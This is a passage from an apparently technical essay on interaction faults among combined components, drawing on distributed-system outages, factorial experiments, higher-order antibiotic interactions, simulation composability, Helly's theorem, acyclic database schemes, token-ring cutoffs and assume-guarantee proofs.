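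The study also examined in more detail 120 failures among seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including Spark, Flink, Hive and HDFS. In one, Spark, which analyses data, stopped with an error when it read compressed files from HDFS. HDFS reported the size of a compressed file as −1, which its own rules allowed, but Spark's rules required every size to be zero or more.

The study can't show how many systems such failures usually involve, because its method largely fixed the number. Tang and colleagues searched for reports that named at least two of the seven systems in the title or summary, then listed each failure under one pair, such as Spark and HDFS. A failure that needed a third system would still appear in the table as a pair. Yuan and colleagues measured the number of participants, but many of those participants were copies of one program. An engineer with a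 component library needs a count of different components from a study whose method didn't fix that count in advance. Among the studies of real failures described so far, the Drupal study comes closest.

One of the Google incidents shows why the count can be ambiguous even when the cause is known. A monitor that was no longer registered reported zero usage to the system that sets resource quotas. The quota system treated this as the expected load of Google's User-ID system and cut the User-ID system's resources, causing an outage that also affected YouTube and Gmail. The misunderstanding was between two systems, but the failure occurred in a third. Testing only the monitor and the quota system would have triggered the fault, but the reduced quota might have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know what the User-ID system needed.

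Longer chains are possible. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes self-sustaining cascading failures, in which a fault spreads from one component to others and reproduces itself. The number of components that disagreed at the start would be a poor guide to how many must be running for such a failure to continue.

Even when a failure involves just two systems, running them together once may not reveal it. Flink, another data-processing system, requests computing resources from the resource manager YARN and repeats the request every half second. YARN responds in time when the job is small but takes longer when it is large, so Flink adds new requests to those still waiting. In the reported case, the total passed 4,000 and overloaded YARN. A test of the two systems together would reveal this failure only if the job was large enough.

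Testing a pair of systems more thoroughly can still find many failures. Tang and colleagues wrote data through one interface of Spark or Hive, read it back through another, and checked whether it had changed, using different combinations of interfaces, storage formats and data types. They found 15 discrepancies in versions that already included fixes for many earlier ones, and developers acknowledged nine of them. In one, BYTE or SHORT values written through Spark's DataFrame interface in Avro format became unreadable. That failure occurs only with a particular combination of interface, format and data type, so testers who only checked that Spark and Hive could exchange a table might never see it.

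## Interactions in physical experiments and in joined simulation models

Software testers judge a program against what its developers meant it to do. A world-model component also has to match the world, so a composite can be wrong even if all its code does what the developers intended.

Suppose one component predicts how rain affects a car's stopping distance, and another predicts the effect of worn tyres. On a dry road with good tyres, the car stops in 40 metres. The first component correctly predicts 50 metres in the rain, and the second correctly predicts 45 metres with worn tyres. The composite adds both effects and predicts 55 metres. The real car needs 70, because worn tyres can't clear the water from under the tread.

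This is a model error, not a coding error such as adding the 5 metres twice. The program meets its specification, but the specification leaves out an effect that appears only when rain and worn tyres occur together. A programmer reviewing both components would find nothing to fix, and only a measurement on a real car or a better model would reveal the error.

The number of factors involved in such errors depends on how effects combine in the world, so bug reports are little help. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary several factors at once.

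### Measuring an interaction

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the chosen settings of its factors, usually two settings per factor. An online textbook chapter, *The 2^k Factorial Design*, gives the example of a chemical process with two factors, reactant concentration and catalyst amount, and three runs of each combination.

| Reactant | Catalyst | Total yield of three runs | Average yield |
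|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 80 | 26.7 |
| high | low | 100 | 33.3 |
| low | high | 60 | 20.0 |
| high | high | 90 | 30.0 |

More reactant raises the yield by 6.7 when there is little catalyst and by 10 when there is more. The main effect of the reactant is the average of the two, 8.3. The two-way interaction is half the difference between them:

$$AB = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{ab} - y_b) - (y_a - y_0)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(30.0 - 20.0) - (33.3 - 26.7)\right] \approx 1.7$$

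Here y₀ is the average yield with both factors low, and the letters after the other y's show which factors are high. If the reactant had the same effect at both levels of catalyst, the interaction would be zero. Runs with identical settings differed by as much as 5 units, so an interaction of 1.7 could easily be noise. For the car, the same formula halves the 15 metres the composite missed, giving an interaction of 7.5 metres.

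A three-way interaction measures how much a two-way interaction depends on a third factor. Suppose rain and worn tyres together add 15 metres more to a car's stopping distance than the sum of their separate effects when the car is empty, and 35 metres more when it is loaded. By convention, the two-way interaction is half of this excess, so it is 7.5 metres for the empty car and 17.5 for the loaded one. The three-way interaction is half the difference between those two values, or 5 metres. An experimenter who tested only the empty car would predict the loaded car's stopping distance badly, even with an accurate estimate of how rain and tyres interact in the empty one.

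### Interactions in engineering experiments

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, analysed 113 data sets from published experiments. They called an effect active if it stood out statistically from the noise. About 41% of the possible main effects were active, compared with 11% of the two-way interactions and a smaller share of the three-way interactions.

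They also examined whether interactions occur mainly between factors that matter individually. A two-way interaction was active about a third of the time when both factors had active main effects, about one time in twenty when only one did, and less than one time in a hundred when neither did. If main effects are active independently of one another, these rates imply that both factors have active main effects in roughly two thirds of active two-way interactions, and at least one does in nearly all of them.

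Because of this pattern, experimenters can look first for interactions among the factors with large main effects. But testing each part alone can still miss a fault. Suppose a fault occurs only when A and B are both on. Switching A on makes no difference if B is off and always causes a failure if B is on, so the main effect of A is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is certain failure. The main effect of B and the interaction are also 0.5. Both parts appear active even though neither causes a failure alone, because a main effect is an average over the other factor's settings.

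The low share of active three-way interactions can also be misleading, because so many are possible. An experiment with seven factors has 7 main effects, 21 two-way interactions and 35 three-way interactions. At the rates above, about three main effects and two two-way interactions would be active. If only one three-way interaction in twenty were active, there would still be about two. Three-way interactions together may therefore matter nearly as much as two-way interactions, even though any single one is unlikely to matter, unless their effects are much smaller.

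### Combinations of antibiotics

Interactions seem to be far more common when several antibiotics act on the same bacteria. In *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) tested eight antibiotics at three low doses, chosen to slow growth by about 1%, 5% or 10%. They measured growth under 251 two-drug, 1,512 three-drug, 5,670 four-drug and 13,608 five-drug combinations, counting different doses separately.

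They defined two kinds of interaction. A net interaction is any difference between the actual growth and the growth expected if each drug acted independently. An emergent interaction is what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller groups. If w is growth as a fraction of growth without drugs, the emergent interaction of three drugs is

$$E_3 = w_{123} - w_1 w_{23} - w_2 w_{13} - w_3 w_{12} + 2\,w_1 w_2 w_3 .$$

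Suppose each drug alone reduces growth to 0.8 of its level without drugs. If the drugs acted independently, any two would reduce it to 0.64 and all three to about 0.51. Suppose instead that drugs 1 and 2 reinforce each other and together reduce growth to 0.4, while drug 3 acts independently. All three then reduce growth to 0.32. The net interaction is 0.32 − 0.51 = −0.19, but E₃ is zero because the interaction between drugs 1 and 2 accounts for all of it. If every pair had acted independently and the three drugs together had still reduced growth to 0.32, E₃ would also have been −0.19.

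Only emergent interactions are evidence that small groups are not enough. A net interaction among five drugs may come from any of the ten pairs they contain, so net interactions should become more common as drugs are added even if drugs interact only in pairs.

Tekin and colleagues found that both kinds of interaction became more frequent with more drugs. Wolpert (2018), in *8,000 new antibiotic combinations are surprisingly effective, UCLA biologists report*, says the drugs worked better than expected in 1,676 of the four-drug combinations tested (30%) and 6,443 of the five-drug combinations (47%). These are probably net interactions, since Live Science's *Antibiotic 'Cocktails' Could Fight Resistant Bugs* describes them as a comparison with the drugs' individual effects. Another 2,331 four-drug and 5,199 five-drug combinations worked less well than expected, but those counts may use the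 emergent definition, so adding the two sets would be a mistake.

Emergent interactions tended towards antagonism, meaning that the drugs worked less well together than their effects in smaller groups would predict. Only 26% of the emergent antagonisms among three drugs, and 11% of those among five, were also net antagonisms, in which the drugs worked less well together than their individual effects would predict. A five-drug mixture could therefore work at least as well as predicted from its individual drugs, and still do worse than predicted from all its pairs, triples and groups of four.

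The cutoffs affect how many interactions the study finds. The researchers rescaled each result and called it synergistic below −0.5 and antagonistic above 0.5. If two drugs each reduce growth to 90%, the expected growth with both is 81%. If −1 stands for no growth and 1 for the same growth as with one drug alone, the pair is synergistic when growth is below about 40% and antagonistic when it is above 85.5%. The cutoff for antagonism is then only 4.5 percentage points above the expected growth, a difference that noise in a single measurement could easily produce. The researchers used the median of at least three repeats of each experiment, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

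*When more is less* (Beppler et al., 2017) examined a more extreme pattern called suppression, in which adding a drug makes the bacteria grow faster. The study tested all 364 possible trios of 14 antibiotics on each of three bacterial strains. Suppression occurred in 17% of the three-drug combinations and 5% of the two-drug combinations. In 97% of the cases of three-drug suppression, the bacteria grew less under all three drugs than under any single drug, but more than under one of the pairs. Comparing the trio only with the single drugs would therefore have missed the suppression.

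Some of the increase from 5% to 17% is expected, because a trio allows more comparisons than a pair. A pair is suppressive if growth is higher than under at least one of its two drugs alone, while a trio can be compared with three single drugs and three pairs. If each comparison had the same independent chance of showing suppression, a 5% rate for pairs would imply about 14% for trios. The figures are therefore good evidence that interactions are easy to miss, but weaker evidence that the third drug brings a new kind of interaction.

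### Predicting ten drugs from pairs

Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They measured the effects of ten antibiotics on *E. coli*, singly and in all 45 pairs, at 13 dose levels, and used the results to predict the effects of larger mixtures. Of the pairs, 17 were antagonistic, 7 were synergistic and 21 showed no clear interaction.

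Their formula, the dose model, assumes that each drug changes the effective dose of every other drug. For example, a bacterium exposed to two antagonistic drugs behaves as if it had received less of them. The researchers fitted two numbers to each pair, one for each drug's influence on the other. For a larger mixture, they combined all the pairwise influences to calculate each drug's effective dose, then multiplied the effects the drugs would have at those doses. The formula has no terms specific to groups of three or more drugs.

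The researchers tested the predictions on 115 of the 968 possible mixtures of three to ten drugs. The dose model explained between 88% and 96% of the variation, depending on the number of drugs, while a model with no interactions explained between 50% and 85%. The dose model's typical error was 0.077 on the growth scale, about the same as the difference between repeated measurements (0.078). None of the 115 mixtures differed significantly from its prediction after they corrected for the number of tests. Each mixture had only two or three repeats, so the researchers could have missed modest deviations. The model also did well on nine combinations of up to five drugs against the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

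The two studies used different drugs, doses and strains, which may account for some of the disagreement, but much of it is about what "emergent" means. Katzir and colleagues point out that an interaction is emergent when a formula fails to predict it from pairs, so whether it is emergent depends on the formula. E₃ multiplies and subtracts the pair measurements. The dose model uses the same kind of measurements in a more complicated way, and can therefore predict a result that would be emergent under E₃. Discussing an earlier paper on the dose model, Tekin and colleagues had already argued that such formulas may help to explain how emergent interactions arise but do not explain them away.

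For someone deciding whether to test triples, how well pair data predict the full mixture matters more than how the interaction is labelled. If pair data predict a mixture of ten drugs to within the noise, testing the triples adds little, whatever the value of E₃. Ten drugs at ten doses have 10 billion combinations, while the dose model needs about 500 measurements. But the model also needs a formula that suits the domain, and the measurements must quantify how strongly each pair interacts at several doses, not only show that it "works".

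### How the scale creates or removes an interaction

Suppose a bacterial population doubles once an hour. Drug A reduces this to 0.8 doublings an hour, drug B to 0.7, and both together to 0.5. The reductions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the drugs' effects on the growth rate add, and there is no interaction. Starting from one cell, the count after ten hours is 1,024 without drugs, 256 with A, 128 with B and 32 with both. Drug A lowers the count by 768 and drug B by 896, so adding the effects would predict a negative count. On this scale the drugs appear to interact strongly, but the interaction disappears if we take logarithms of the counts.

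Russ and Kishony (2018), in *Additivity of inhibitory effects in multidrug combinations*, tested two common definitions of "no interaction" against each other. Under Bliss's definition, the drugs' effects add, or multiply if the experimenter measures total yield instead of growth rate. Under Loewe's, the doses add, so half the dose of one drug plus half the dose of another should have the same effect as a full dose of either.

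Loewe's and Bliss's definitions give similar answers for pairs of drugs but diverge for larger mixtures. Suppose each drug's effect follows a typical S-shaped curve (a Hill coefficient of 2), and measure the total dose in units of what a single drug needs to halve growth. Loewe's definition predicts that any mixture will need a total of 1, while Bliss's predicts 1.15 for two drugs and 2.3 for ten. If ten drugs needed 2.3, they would show no interaction by Bliss's definition and strong antagonism by Loewe's.

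Russ and Kishony tested 172 combinations of up to ten drugs on three species of bacteria and one yeast. They could not tell from pairs of drugs whether Bliss's or Loewe's definition was better, but as the number of drugs grew, Bliss's predictions stayed accurate and Loewe's became steadily worse. The dose needed to halve growth rose roughly with the square root of the number of drugs. They concluded that Bliss's definition is the better default for diverse drugs. That conclusion is about the average, and individual mixtures can differ a good deal from Bliss's predictions, as Katzir and colleagues found.

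A change of scale can't remove every interaction. If a drug slows growth alone but speeds it up when added to a particular pair of drugs, no scale that keeps the results in the same order can make its effect constant. The stopping distances are a milder case. Rain multiplies the distance by 1.25 and worn tyres multiply it by 1.125, so a composite that multiplied the effects would predict about 56 metres, which is hardly better than the 55 metres predicted by adding them.

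Software studies mostly record only pass or fail, which can make the order of an interaction look higher than it would on a physical scale. If three loads of 4 tonnes each are placed on a bridge that can carry 10 tonnes, their effects on the strain add, so an engineer who measures the strain finds no interaction. But the bridge fails only when all three loads are present, so the failure has degree 3. Pass/fail results can also hide an interaction. Two drugs may interact strongly without changing whether the bacteria survive, and a test that recorded only survival would miss this.

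The interaction rule from NIST's studies of failure reports and the results of Li, Sudarsanam and Frey therefore measure different things, although both suggest that low-order interactions usually dominate in systems that people design. One plausible reason is that engineers try to keep parts separate and choose settings at which a machine behaves predictably. No one designed bacteria to respond predictably to antibiotics. Data on pairs of drugs may still be enough to predict those responses with the right formula, but finding the formula required measuring much larger mixtures.

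### Whether valid simulations stay valid when joined

Developers of simulations have long wanted to assemble new systems from repositories of existing components. Weisel's dissertation, *Models, Composability, and Validity* (2004), distinguishes syntactic composability, which means that the components can be connected, from semantic composability, which means that the models inside them make sense together. The rain and tyre components are syntactically composable, since both output metres and a program can add their results, but they are not semantically composable.

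A model is valid if people can rely on it in place of the real system for a particular purpose. In their formal theory, Petty and Weisel define a model as a mathematical function and judge its validity by comparing its results with those of a perfect model of the same system. Few practical models match exactly, so validity normally means being close enough over some range of conditions.

Closeness of this kind can disappear when models are joined. Suppose one model predicts the temperature of a boiler to within 2 degrees, which is good enough for its users. A second model correctly predicts that a safety valve opens at 100 degrees. The boiler is about to reach 101 degrees, but the first model predicts 99. The joined model therefore wrongly predicts that the valve will stay shut, even though each model is valid by its own standards.

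One such example is enough to show that valid parts don't guarantee a valid whole. In a mailing-list exchange among modellers, one participant recalled a proof of a stronger claim, by Petty, that "you cannot make any assertions" about the validity of two valid models joined together. Waites (2021) replied in *Credibility "for EACH USE"* that he thought this was very likely true in general, but that he would like to see the proof, and he described a case in which one can say something about the joined model's validity.

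His case is a system whose rate of change is the sum of two parts, each with its own model. A program can move the first model forward by a short time step, then the second, and repeat. Suppose a tap adds 10 litres a minute to an empty tank, which leaks at a rate of 10% of its contents per minute. After one minute the tank should hold 9.52 litres. Running the tap for the whole minute and then the leak gives 9.05 litres, while alternating between them in ten shorter steps gives 9.47. The error shrinks in proportion to the step, so the modeller can make it as small as necessary.

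This guarantee depends on the combined rate equalling the sum of the two rates. If the tap slowed down as the tank filled, the sum would leave out that interaction, and shorter steps would bring the program's result closer to a wrong answer.

Another guarantee applies when one model feeds another whose output changes gradually with its input. If the first model's error is at most e₁, the second adds at most e₂ of its own, and a change of one unit in the second model's input changes its output by at most L, then the error of the joined model is at most e₂ + L·e₁. Suppose the boiler's temperature fed a pressure model that was accurate to 0.1 bar and whose output changed by at most 0.1 bar per degree. The 2-degree error would then leave the pressure wrong by at most 0.3 bar. The bound doesn't apply to the valve, because a tiny change in temperature near 100 degrees switches it from shut to open.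 It also requires the first model's output to stay within the second model's validated range.

Successful composites may not show how well a set of components would combine in general. An appendix on social and behavioural modelling from the National Academies warns that developers have strong reasons to be unclear about their models' shortcomings. They may claim composability when they have only made particular components work together within a narrow domain. Components that the same team built for one purpose probably share assumptions about what to leave out, so their success together is weak evidence of how they would behave alongside components from elsewhere.

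## Faults that no small group of components reveals

Five components share a power supply that can deliver 14 units, and each draws 3. Any four draw 12 units and run without trouble, but all five draw 15 and overload the supply. An engineer could test every single component, pair, triple and group of four and see no failure in 30 tests, because the fault has degree 5.

NIST's studies of failure reports suggest that faults of such high degree are rare, but it is easy to construct one of any degree.

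### Deadlocks and incompatible conditions

Suppose four processes are arranged in a ring, and each needs two resources to finish. Process 1 holds resource 1 and waits for resource 2, process 2 holds resource 2 and waits for resource 3, and so on round to process 4, which waits for resource 1. None of them can continue. If process 3 is absent, resource 3 is free, so process 2 takes it, finishes and releases both its resources. Process 1 can then finish, followed by process 4. The same argument works whichever process is missing and however many there are, so a deadlock in a ring of n processes has degree n.

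The third construction has three variables, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1, and three components that each impose one condition. It uses no resources.

| Conditions | A solution |
|---|---|
| x ≠ y and y ≠ z | x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 |
| y ≠ z and z ≠ x | x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 |
| z ≠ x and x ≠ y | x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 |
| all three | none |

If three variables can take only two values, at least two of them must be equal. Three neighbouring radio transmitters that all need different channels have this problem if only two channels exist. A longer loop of "differs" conditions can't be satisfied either if the number of conditions is odd, because the value flips at each condition and an odd number of flips can't lead back to the starting value. Removing any one condition leaves a chain that is easy to satisfy. A loop with an even number of conditions can be made unsatisfiable by changing one "differs"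 to "equals", which makes the number of flips odd.

For every t, some faults of degree t + 1 do not appear in any smaller group of components. The simplest example is t + 1 components that each need one unit of a resource when only t units are available. *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* (Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, 2017) makes the same point about memory and computing time, which n features can exhaust even when n − 1 do not.

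More tests of the same kind don't help. If a library has forty components that each draw 3 units from the supply of 14, all 102,090 groups of up to four pass, and all 658,008 groups of five fail.

### Shared limits in real systems

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 25 November 2020 had the same structure as the power supply example. Amazon Kinesis, a service that processes streams of data, had many thousands of front-end servers. Each ran a thread for every other front-end server, so each new server added one thread to each of the others. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), a "relatively small addition of capacity" pushed every server over the operating system's thread limit. The servers could no longer build the map they used to route requests.

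Engineers first suspected a memory shortage and took over four hours to find the cause. The service recovered fully about 17 hours after the first alarms. Nothing was wrong with the new servers themselves. A test with ten servers would have passed, although someone who counted the threads would have found nine per server for this purpose and could have calculated when a growing fleet would reach the limit.

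AWS planned to use fewer, larger servers and to divide the fleet into cells, each small enough to fall within a range that engineers had already tested. This avoids the need to predict how a large composite will behave from the behaviour of small ones, but it works only if the system can be divided.

*Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) collects 38 bugs that typically appear only in large deployments of systems such as Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. In one Cassandra bug, removing a machine made all the others recalculate how to divide the data. The work grew roughly with the cube of the number of machines, so a cluster of 200 had at least 64 times as much work as a cluster of 50. The calculation delayed the messages that machines send to show they are running, so machines began to mark live neighbours as dead. Developers made the calculation faster, but the problem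 came back when Cassandra began to divide each machine into many virtual ones, 256 for example.

Errors can build up in a similar way. Suppose each model in a chain doubles any error in its input and adds up to 1 unit of its own. The worst-case error is 1 unit after one model, 3 after two, 7 after three and 15 after four. If users can tolerate 10 units, every chain of three models is acceptable, but a chain of four may not be.

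It is hard to estimate how often these structures cause failures. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues looked specifically for scalability bugs, so their 38 cases are little evidence of how common such bugs are. In the random sample of distributed-system failures by Yuan and colleagues, only 2% needed more than three machines to occur. But shared limits are nearly universal, since components on one computer share its memory and processor. Spare capacity probably keeps failures rare, and a composite uses more of it as it grows. The rarity of such failures in small composites is therefore weak evidence that they will be rare in large ones.

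### Testing a group alone or inside the full composite

An engineer can check a small group of components by running the group alone or by using a covering array to test combinations of its settings inside the full composite. The second method can expose faults that the first cannot.

The difference can be large. For the forty components that overload the supply, nine tests chosen only to cover every pair of settings find a fault that 102,090 tests of isolated groups miss. By the formula quoted earlier for on/off factors, nine tests are enough to cover the pairs. Each component must be on in at least two of those tests, once with a given other component on and once with it off. The nine tests therefore switch components on at least 80 times in total, so at least one test has nine or more components on. Together these draw at least 27 units, which overloads the supply.

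However, coverage inside the composite does not guarantee that tests will find faults of higher degree. Five components have 32 possible configurations, 16 of which have an even number of components on. Those 16 cover every setting of any four components, because the fifth can always be set to make the number even. But none of them has all five on, so the supply never overloads. The 16 configurations with an odd number on give the same coverage and include the one with all five on.

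Swapping "on" and "off" for one component in every test turns the first array into the second. If no rules restrict the combinations, a tester can use such swaps to include the test with everything on, without adding any tests. That test would also trigger the ring deadlock if every process takes its first resource before any takes its second.

The choice of context also changes the apparent degree. In a Cassandra cluster of 200 machines, removing one machine is enough to cause the failure, so a tester who always uses a cluster of that size would record a degree of 1. A tester who starts with no machines and adds them would need about 200. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues note that few developers can afford tests at full scale. They propose running all the machines' software on one computer and replacing slow calculations with pauses of the right length, after which the software receives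 previously recorded results.

### Checking two rules in every possible state

Small groups can reveal more if the tester also creates the conditions that other components would normally produce. Fantechi and colleagues give an example with three rules for a metro train:

- If there is smoke, raise the fire alarm.
- If the alarm is on and the train is running, apply the emergency brake.
- If the train is in a tunnel, disable the emergency brake.

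When smoke appears in a tunnel, the second and third rules conflict. A test of those two rules alone, with smoke present, does not reveal the conflict. No other rule is there to raise the alarm, so the braking rule never acts. The conflict appears immediately if the tester switches the alarm on by hand.

Fantechi and colleagues prove that checking every pair in this way is enough when each rule has a condition and a fixed list of true/false variables to set, and the rules act one at a time. Two rules interact if one can make the other's condition false, or if the result depends on which acts first. Any interaction among three rules then includes an interaction between two of them, which the tester will find if they check each pair in every state that allows both to act.

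The proof excludes limits on memory and time. It also defines interaction so broadly that two processes competing for a resource would count as interacting, because one prevents the other from taking it. A pairwise check would therefore flag neighbours in the ring that deadlocks, but also many systems that share resources safely, so an engineer would still have to work out which warnings matter.

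This helps to explain a disagreement about telephone services. Kawauchi and Ohta, in *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System Based on the Mechanism*, report 82 three-way interactions in 42 of the 120 combinations of services they examined. Other researchers have denied that there are "true" three-way interactions, ones that do not come from a pair. Fantechi and colleagues find no agreed definition. Someone who runs services alone will see more three-way interactions in the same services than someone who checks pairs in every state.

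### Helly's theorem

For some kinds of condition, mathematicians have proved that checking small groups is enough, however many components there are. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, applies to convex conditions. A condition is convex if, whenever two points satisfy it, every point on the straight line between them does too. *Helly's Theorem*, a survey by Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), gives the standard form: for finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space, if every d + 1 of them have a point in common, then some point lies in all of them.

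Suppose forty components share two settings, temperature and pressure, and each component works in some convex region of the temperature–pressure plane. Here d = 2, so an engineer needs to check groups of three. If each of the 9,880 groups has a temperature and pressure at which all three components work, then all forty work together at some temperature and pressure.

Checking components in pairs would not reveal every fault. For example, with temperature x and pressure y in suitable units, three components might require x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 respectively. Any two of these conditions can be met together, at (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1), but no point meets all three.

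To see why triples are enough, take four components such that any three have a working point in common. Let P₁ be a point that suits every component except perhaps component 1, and define P₂, P₃ and P₄ in the same way. Four points in a plane can be arranged in two ways:

1. One point, say P₄, lies inside or on the triangle formed by the others. P₁, P₂ and P₃ all suit component 4, so by convexity the whole triangle does, including P₄. P₄ already suits the other three components.
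2. The points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, say P₁P₂ and P₃P₄. Both P₁ and P₂ suit components 3 and 4, so the crossing point does too. Both P₃ and P₄ suit components 1 and 2, so the crossing point suits all four.

For five components, treat the last two as one component that works only where both do. Any three of the resulting four regions have a common point, because they involve at most four of the original components. Repeating this step extends the result to forty. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) states the theorem in reverse: if no point works for every component, some d + 1 of them already conflict. Testers may find this form more useful.

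The power supply seems to contradict this, since its conditions are convex and yet groups of four reveal nothing. The reason is that each component brings its own variable. If x₁ to x₅ are the amounts drawn, the conditions are

$$x_1 \ge 3,\quad x_2 \ge 3,\quad \ldots,\quad x_5 \ge 3,\quad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \le 14 .$$

There are five variables, so Helly's theorem requires checking groups of six conditions, which is all of them. With forty components, it would require checking groups of 41. The theorem saves work only if the number of shared variables stays small as components are added.

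The conditions on x, y and z fail for another reason, which is that the variables can only be 0 or 1. For those values, x ≠ y is equivalent to x + y = 1, which is a convex condition. The three equations would all hold if x, y and z could each be ½. When all d variables must be whole numbers, Doignon's version of the theorem requires groups of 2^d conditions instead of d + 1. With d continuous variables and k whole-number variables, it requires groups of (d + 1)2^k, so two continuous settings and three whole-number ones need groups of 24.

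Helly's theorem also fails if the conditions aren't convex. Suppose a machine has ten modes and ten components, and each component works in every mode except one, which is different for each component. Any nine components can work together in some mode, but there is no mode in which all ten work.

Amenta and colleagues note that checking pairs of components is enough for the simplest kind of interface, in which each component gives a separate range for each continuous variable, such as 10 to 30 degrees and 1 to 2 bar. This holds for any number of variables, because only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit matter for each one, and these come from at most two components. Designers can therefore make pairwise checks sufficient by stating ranges that don't depend on one another, though this may rule out some combinations that would have worked.

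Even then, the theorem shows only that a suitable point exists. The composite still has to find it and stay there.

### Components that share variables without loops

Database researchers studied a similar problem with tables. Each component can be represented by a table listing the combinations of shared-variable values it allows. Two tables are consistent if every row in each matches at least one row in the other on the columns they share. A collection of tables is consistent if one large table, restricted to the columns of any table in the collection, gives exactly that table.

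*Semijoins of Annotated Relations* (Kolaitis, 2026) gives three tables that are consistent in pairs but not all together. The first allows only rows with A = B, the second only rows with B ≠ C, and the third only rows with C = A. The first and third together imply B = C, which contradicts the second.

Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983), in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, showed that if the arrangement of columns is acyclic, meaning it has no loops of this general kind, tables that are consistent in pairs are also consistent overall. For any arrangement that isn't acyclic, some set of tables with those columns is consistent in pairs but not overall.

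An arrangement is acyclic if its tables can be listed in an order where all the columns each new table shares with earlier tables appear together in a single earlier table. A chain with columns AB, BC and CD is acyclic. The loop AB, BC, CA isn't, because the third table shares A with the first and C with the second. In an acyclic arrangement, a row of the first table can be extended one table at a time, because each new table has to match only one earlier table and consistency in pairs ensures that a matching row exists.

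Two components can run together and still fail this stricter kind of consistency. Suppose the first component in a chain allows only y = 0, the second allows y = z = 0 or y = z = 1, and the third allows only z = 1. Any two of them can run together, but all three can't. The stricter check finds the problem because the second component's row with y = z = 1 matches no row in the first. Deleting that row leaves only y = z = 0, which conflicts with the third component.

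Database researchers call this kind of deletion a semijoin. Kolaitis explains that every acyclic arrangement has a fixed sequence of semijoins that leaves a consistent collection. If the tables end up empty, the components can't work together. An engineer can therefore find conflicts along a whole chain by comparing two tables at a time, but must record which combinations each component allows and pass the restrictions on.

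Adding one more table sometimes removes the difficulty. The arrangement ABC, CDE, EFA contains a loop through A, C and E, but Kolaitis shows that adding a fourth table, ACE, makes it acyclic. In a system of components, the fourth table would be an explicit list of the allowed combinations of the three variables that link the other components. Someone still has to get that list right, so the three-way problem remains, but it is now in one place where it is easier to examine.

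Similar results hold for components that predict how often things happen. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) proves the theorem for tables that record how many times each row occurs, and notes that Vorob'ev characterized the same property for probability distributions in 1962. For any fixed arrangement with loops, deciding whether tables of counts are consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

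### Small rings that represent large ones

If all the components are copies of one program, there is sometimes a number c, called a cutoff, such that if a property holds for all systems of up to c processes, it holds for systems of any size.

Emerson and Namjoshi proved that cutoffs exist for rings that meet certain assumptions, which Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues describe in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013). The processes must be identical and pass a single token round the ring in one direction. The token must carry no information, and every process that receives it must eventually pass it on. The property being checked must not count individual steps, because a token takes longer to go round a larger ring.

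For a property that concerns any k processes, the cutoff is 2k. "No two processes ever use the printer at once" concerns two, so checking rings of up to four processes is enough. The other processes affect these two only by delaying the token. They sit in the two gaps between the pair, and one process in each gap can represent any number. If a property concerns one process, the cutoff is 2. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) uses this result for properties that hold under stated assumptions about every process, provided that no inputs are shared by the whole ring.

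Small changes can remove the guarantee. If the token can carry a single bit, no cutoff exists in general, because the processes can use the bit to communicate and a longer ring can carry out a longer computation. Aminof and colleagues prove that two-way rings also lack cutoffs if processes can choose both where to send the token and where to receive it from.

The deadlocked ring described earlier has no single token, but it shows how a smaller ring differs from a subset of a ring's processes. Removing one of the four processes ends the deadlock because it leaves a gap. A complete ring of two processes, each holding what the other needs, deadlocks just as the ring of four does. *Local Reasoning for Global Convergence of Parameterized Rings* (Farahat and Ebnenasir, 2011) gives exact conditions for rings of any size to be free of deadlock, which engineers can check on one representative process.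 This helps only when one process can represent the others. A library of different components may contain no small ring that resembles the large one.

### Proving that interfaces fit together

In an assume-guarantee proof, engineers check the components' interfaces instead of enumerating groups of components. They write down what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. They then prove that each component meets its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, and that the other components' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

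Each component guarantees to draw at most 3 units from the power supply, which assumes a total draw of at most 14. Five guarantees add up to 15, so the proof fails and reveals the overload without any group tests. Deadlocks need a different kind of guarantee. If every process guarantees to take numbered resources in increasing order, none can wait for a resource with a lower number than one it holds. A ring of waiting processes is then impossible, because the numbers would have to keep rising around the ring and still return to the first one.

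The number of component proofs grows with the number of components, but the number of possible groups of components grows much faster. Checking the combined guarantees may still be difficult if the interfaces are complicated. As a practical example, *Verifying Safety of a Token Coherence Implementation by Parametric Compositional Refinement* combines reasoning by components with a search of reachable states to prove the safety of a detailed protocol that keeps data consistent across memory caches.

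The method requires a precise description of each component, a proof that the component meets it, and care with circular assumptions. Suppose each of two controllers is guaranteed to keep its voltage in range as long as the other does. Both voltages could then go out of range together without violating either guarantee. One remedy is to prove that both voltages start in range, and that each stays in range for one more step if both have been in range so far.

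The interfaces must also list everything that affects whether the composite works. If the Kinesis servers' interface had listed only requests and replies, a proof about it could have been correct and still missed the limit on threads. Testing the full composite can reveal a shared resource that the interfaces omit, so it remains useful even when every stated interface has a proof.

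## Checking small groups of world-model components

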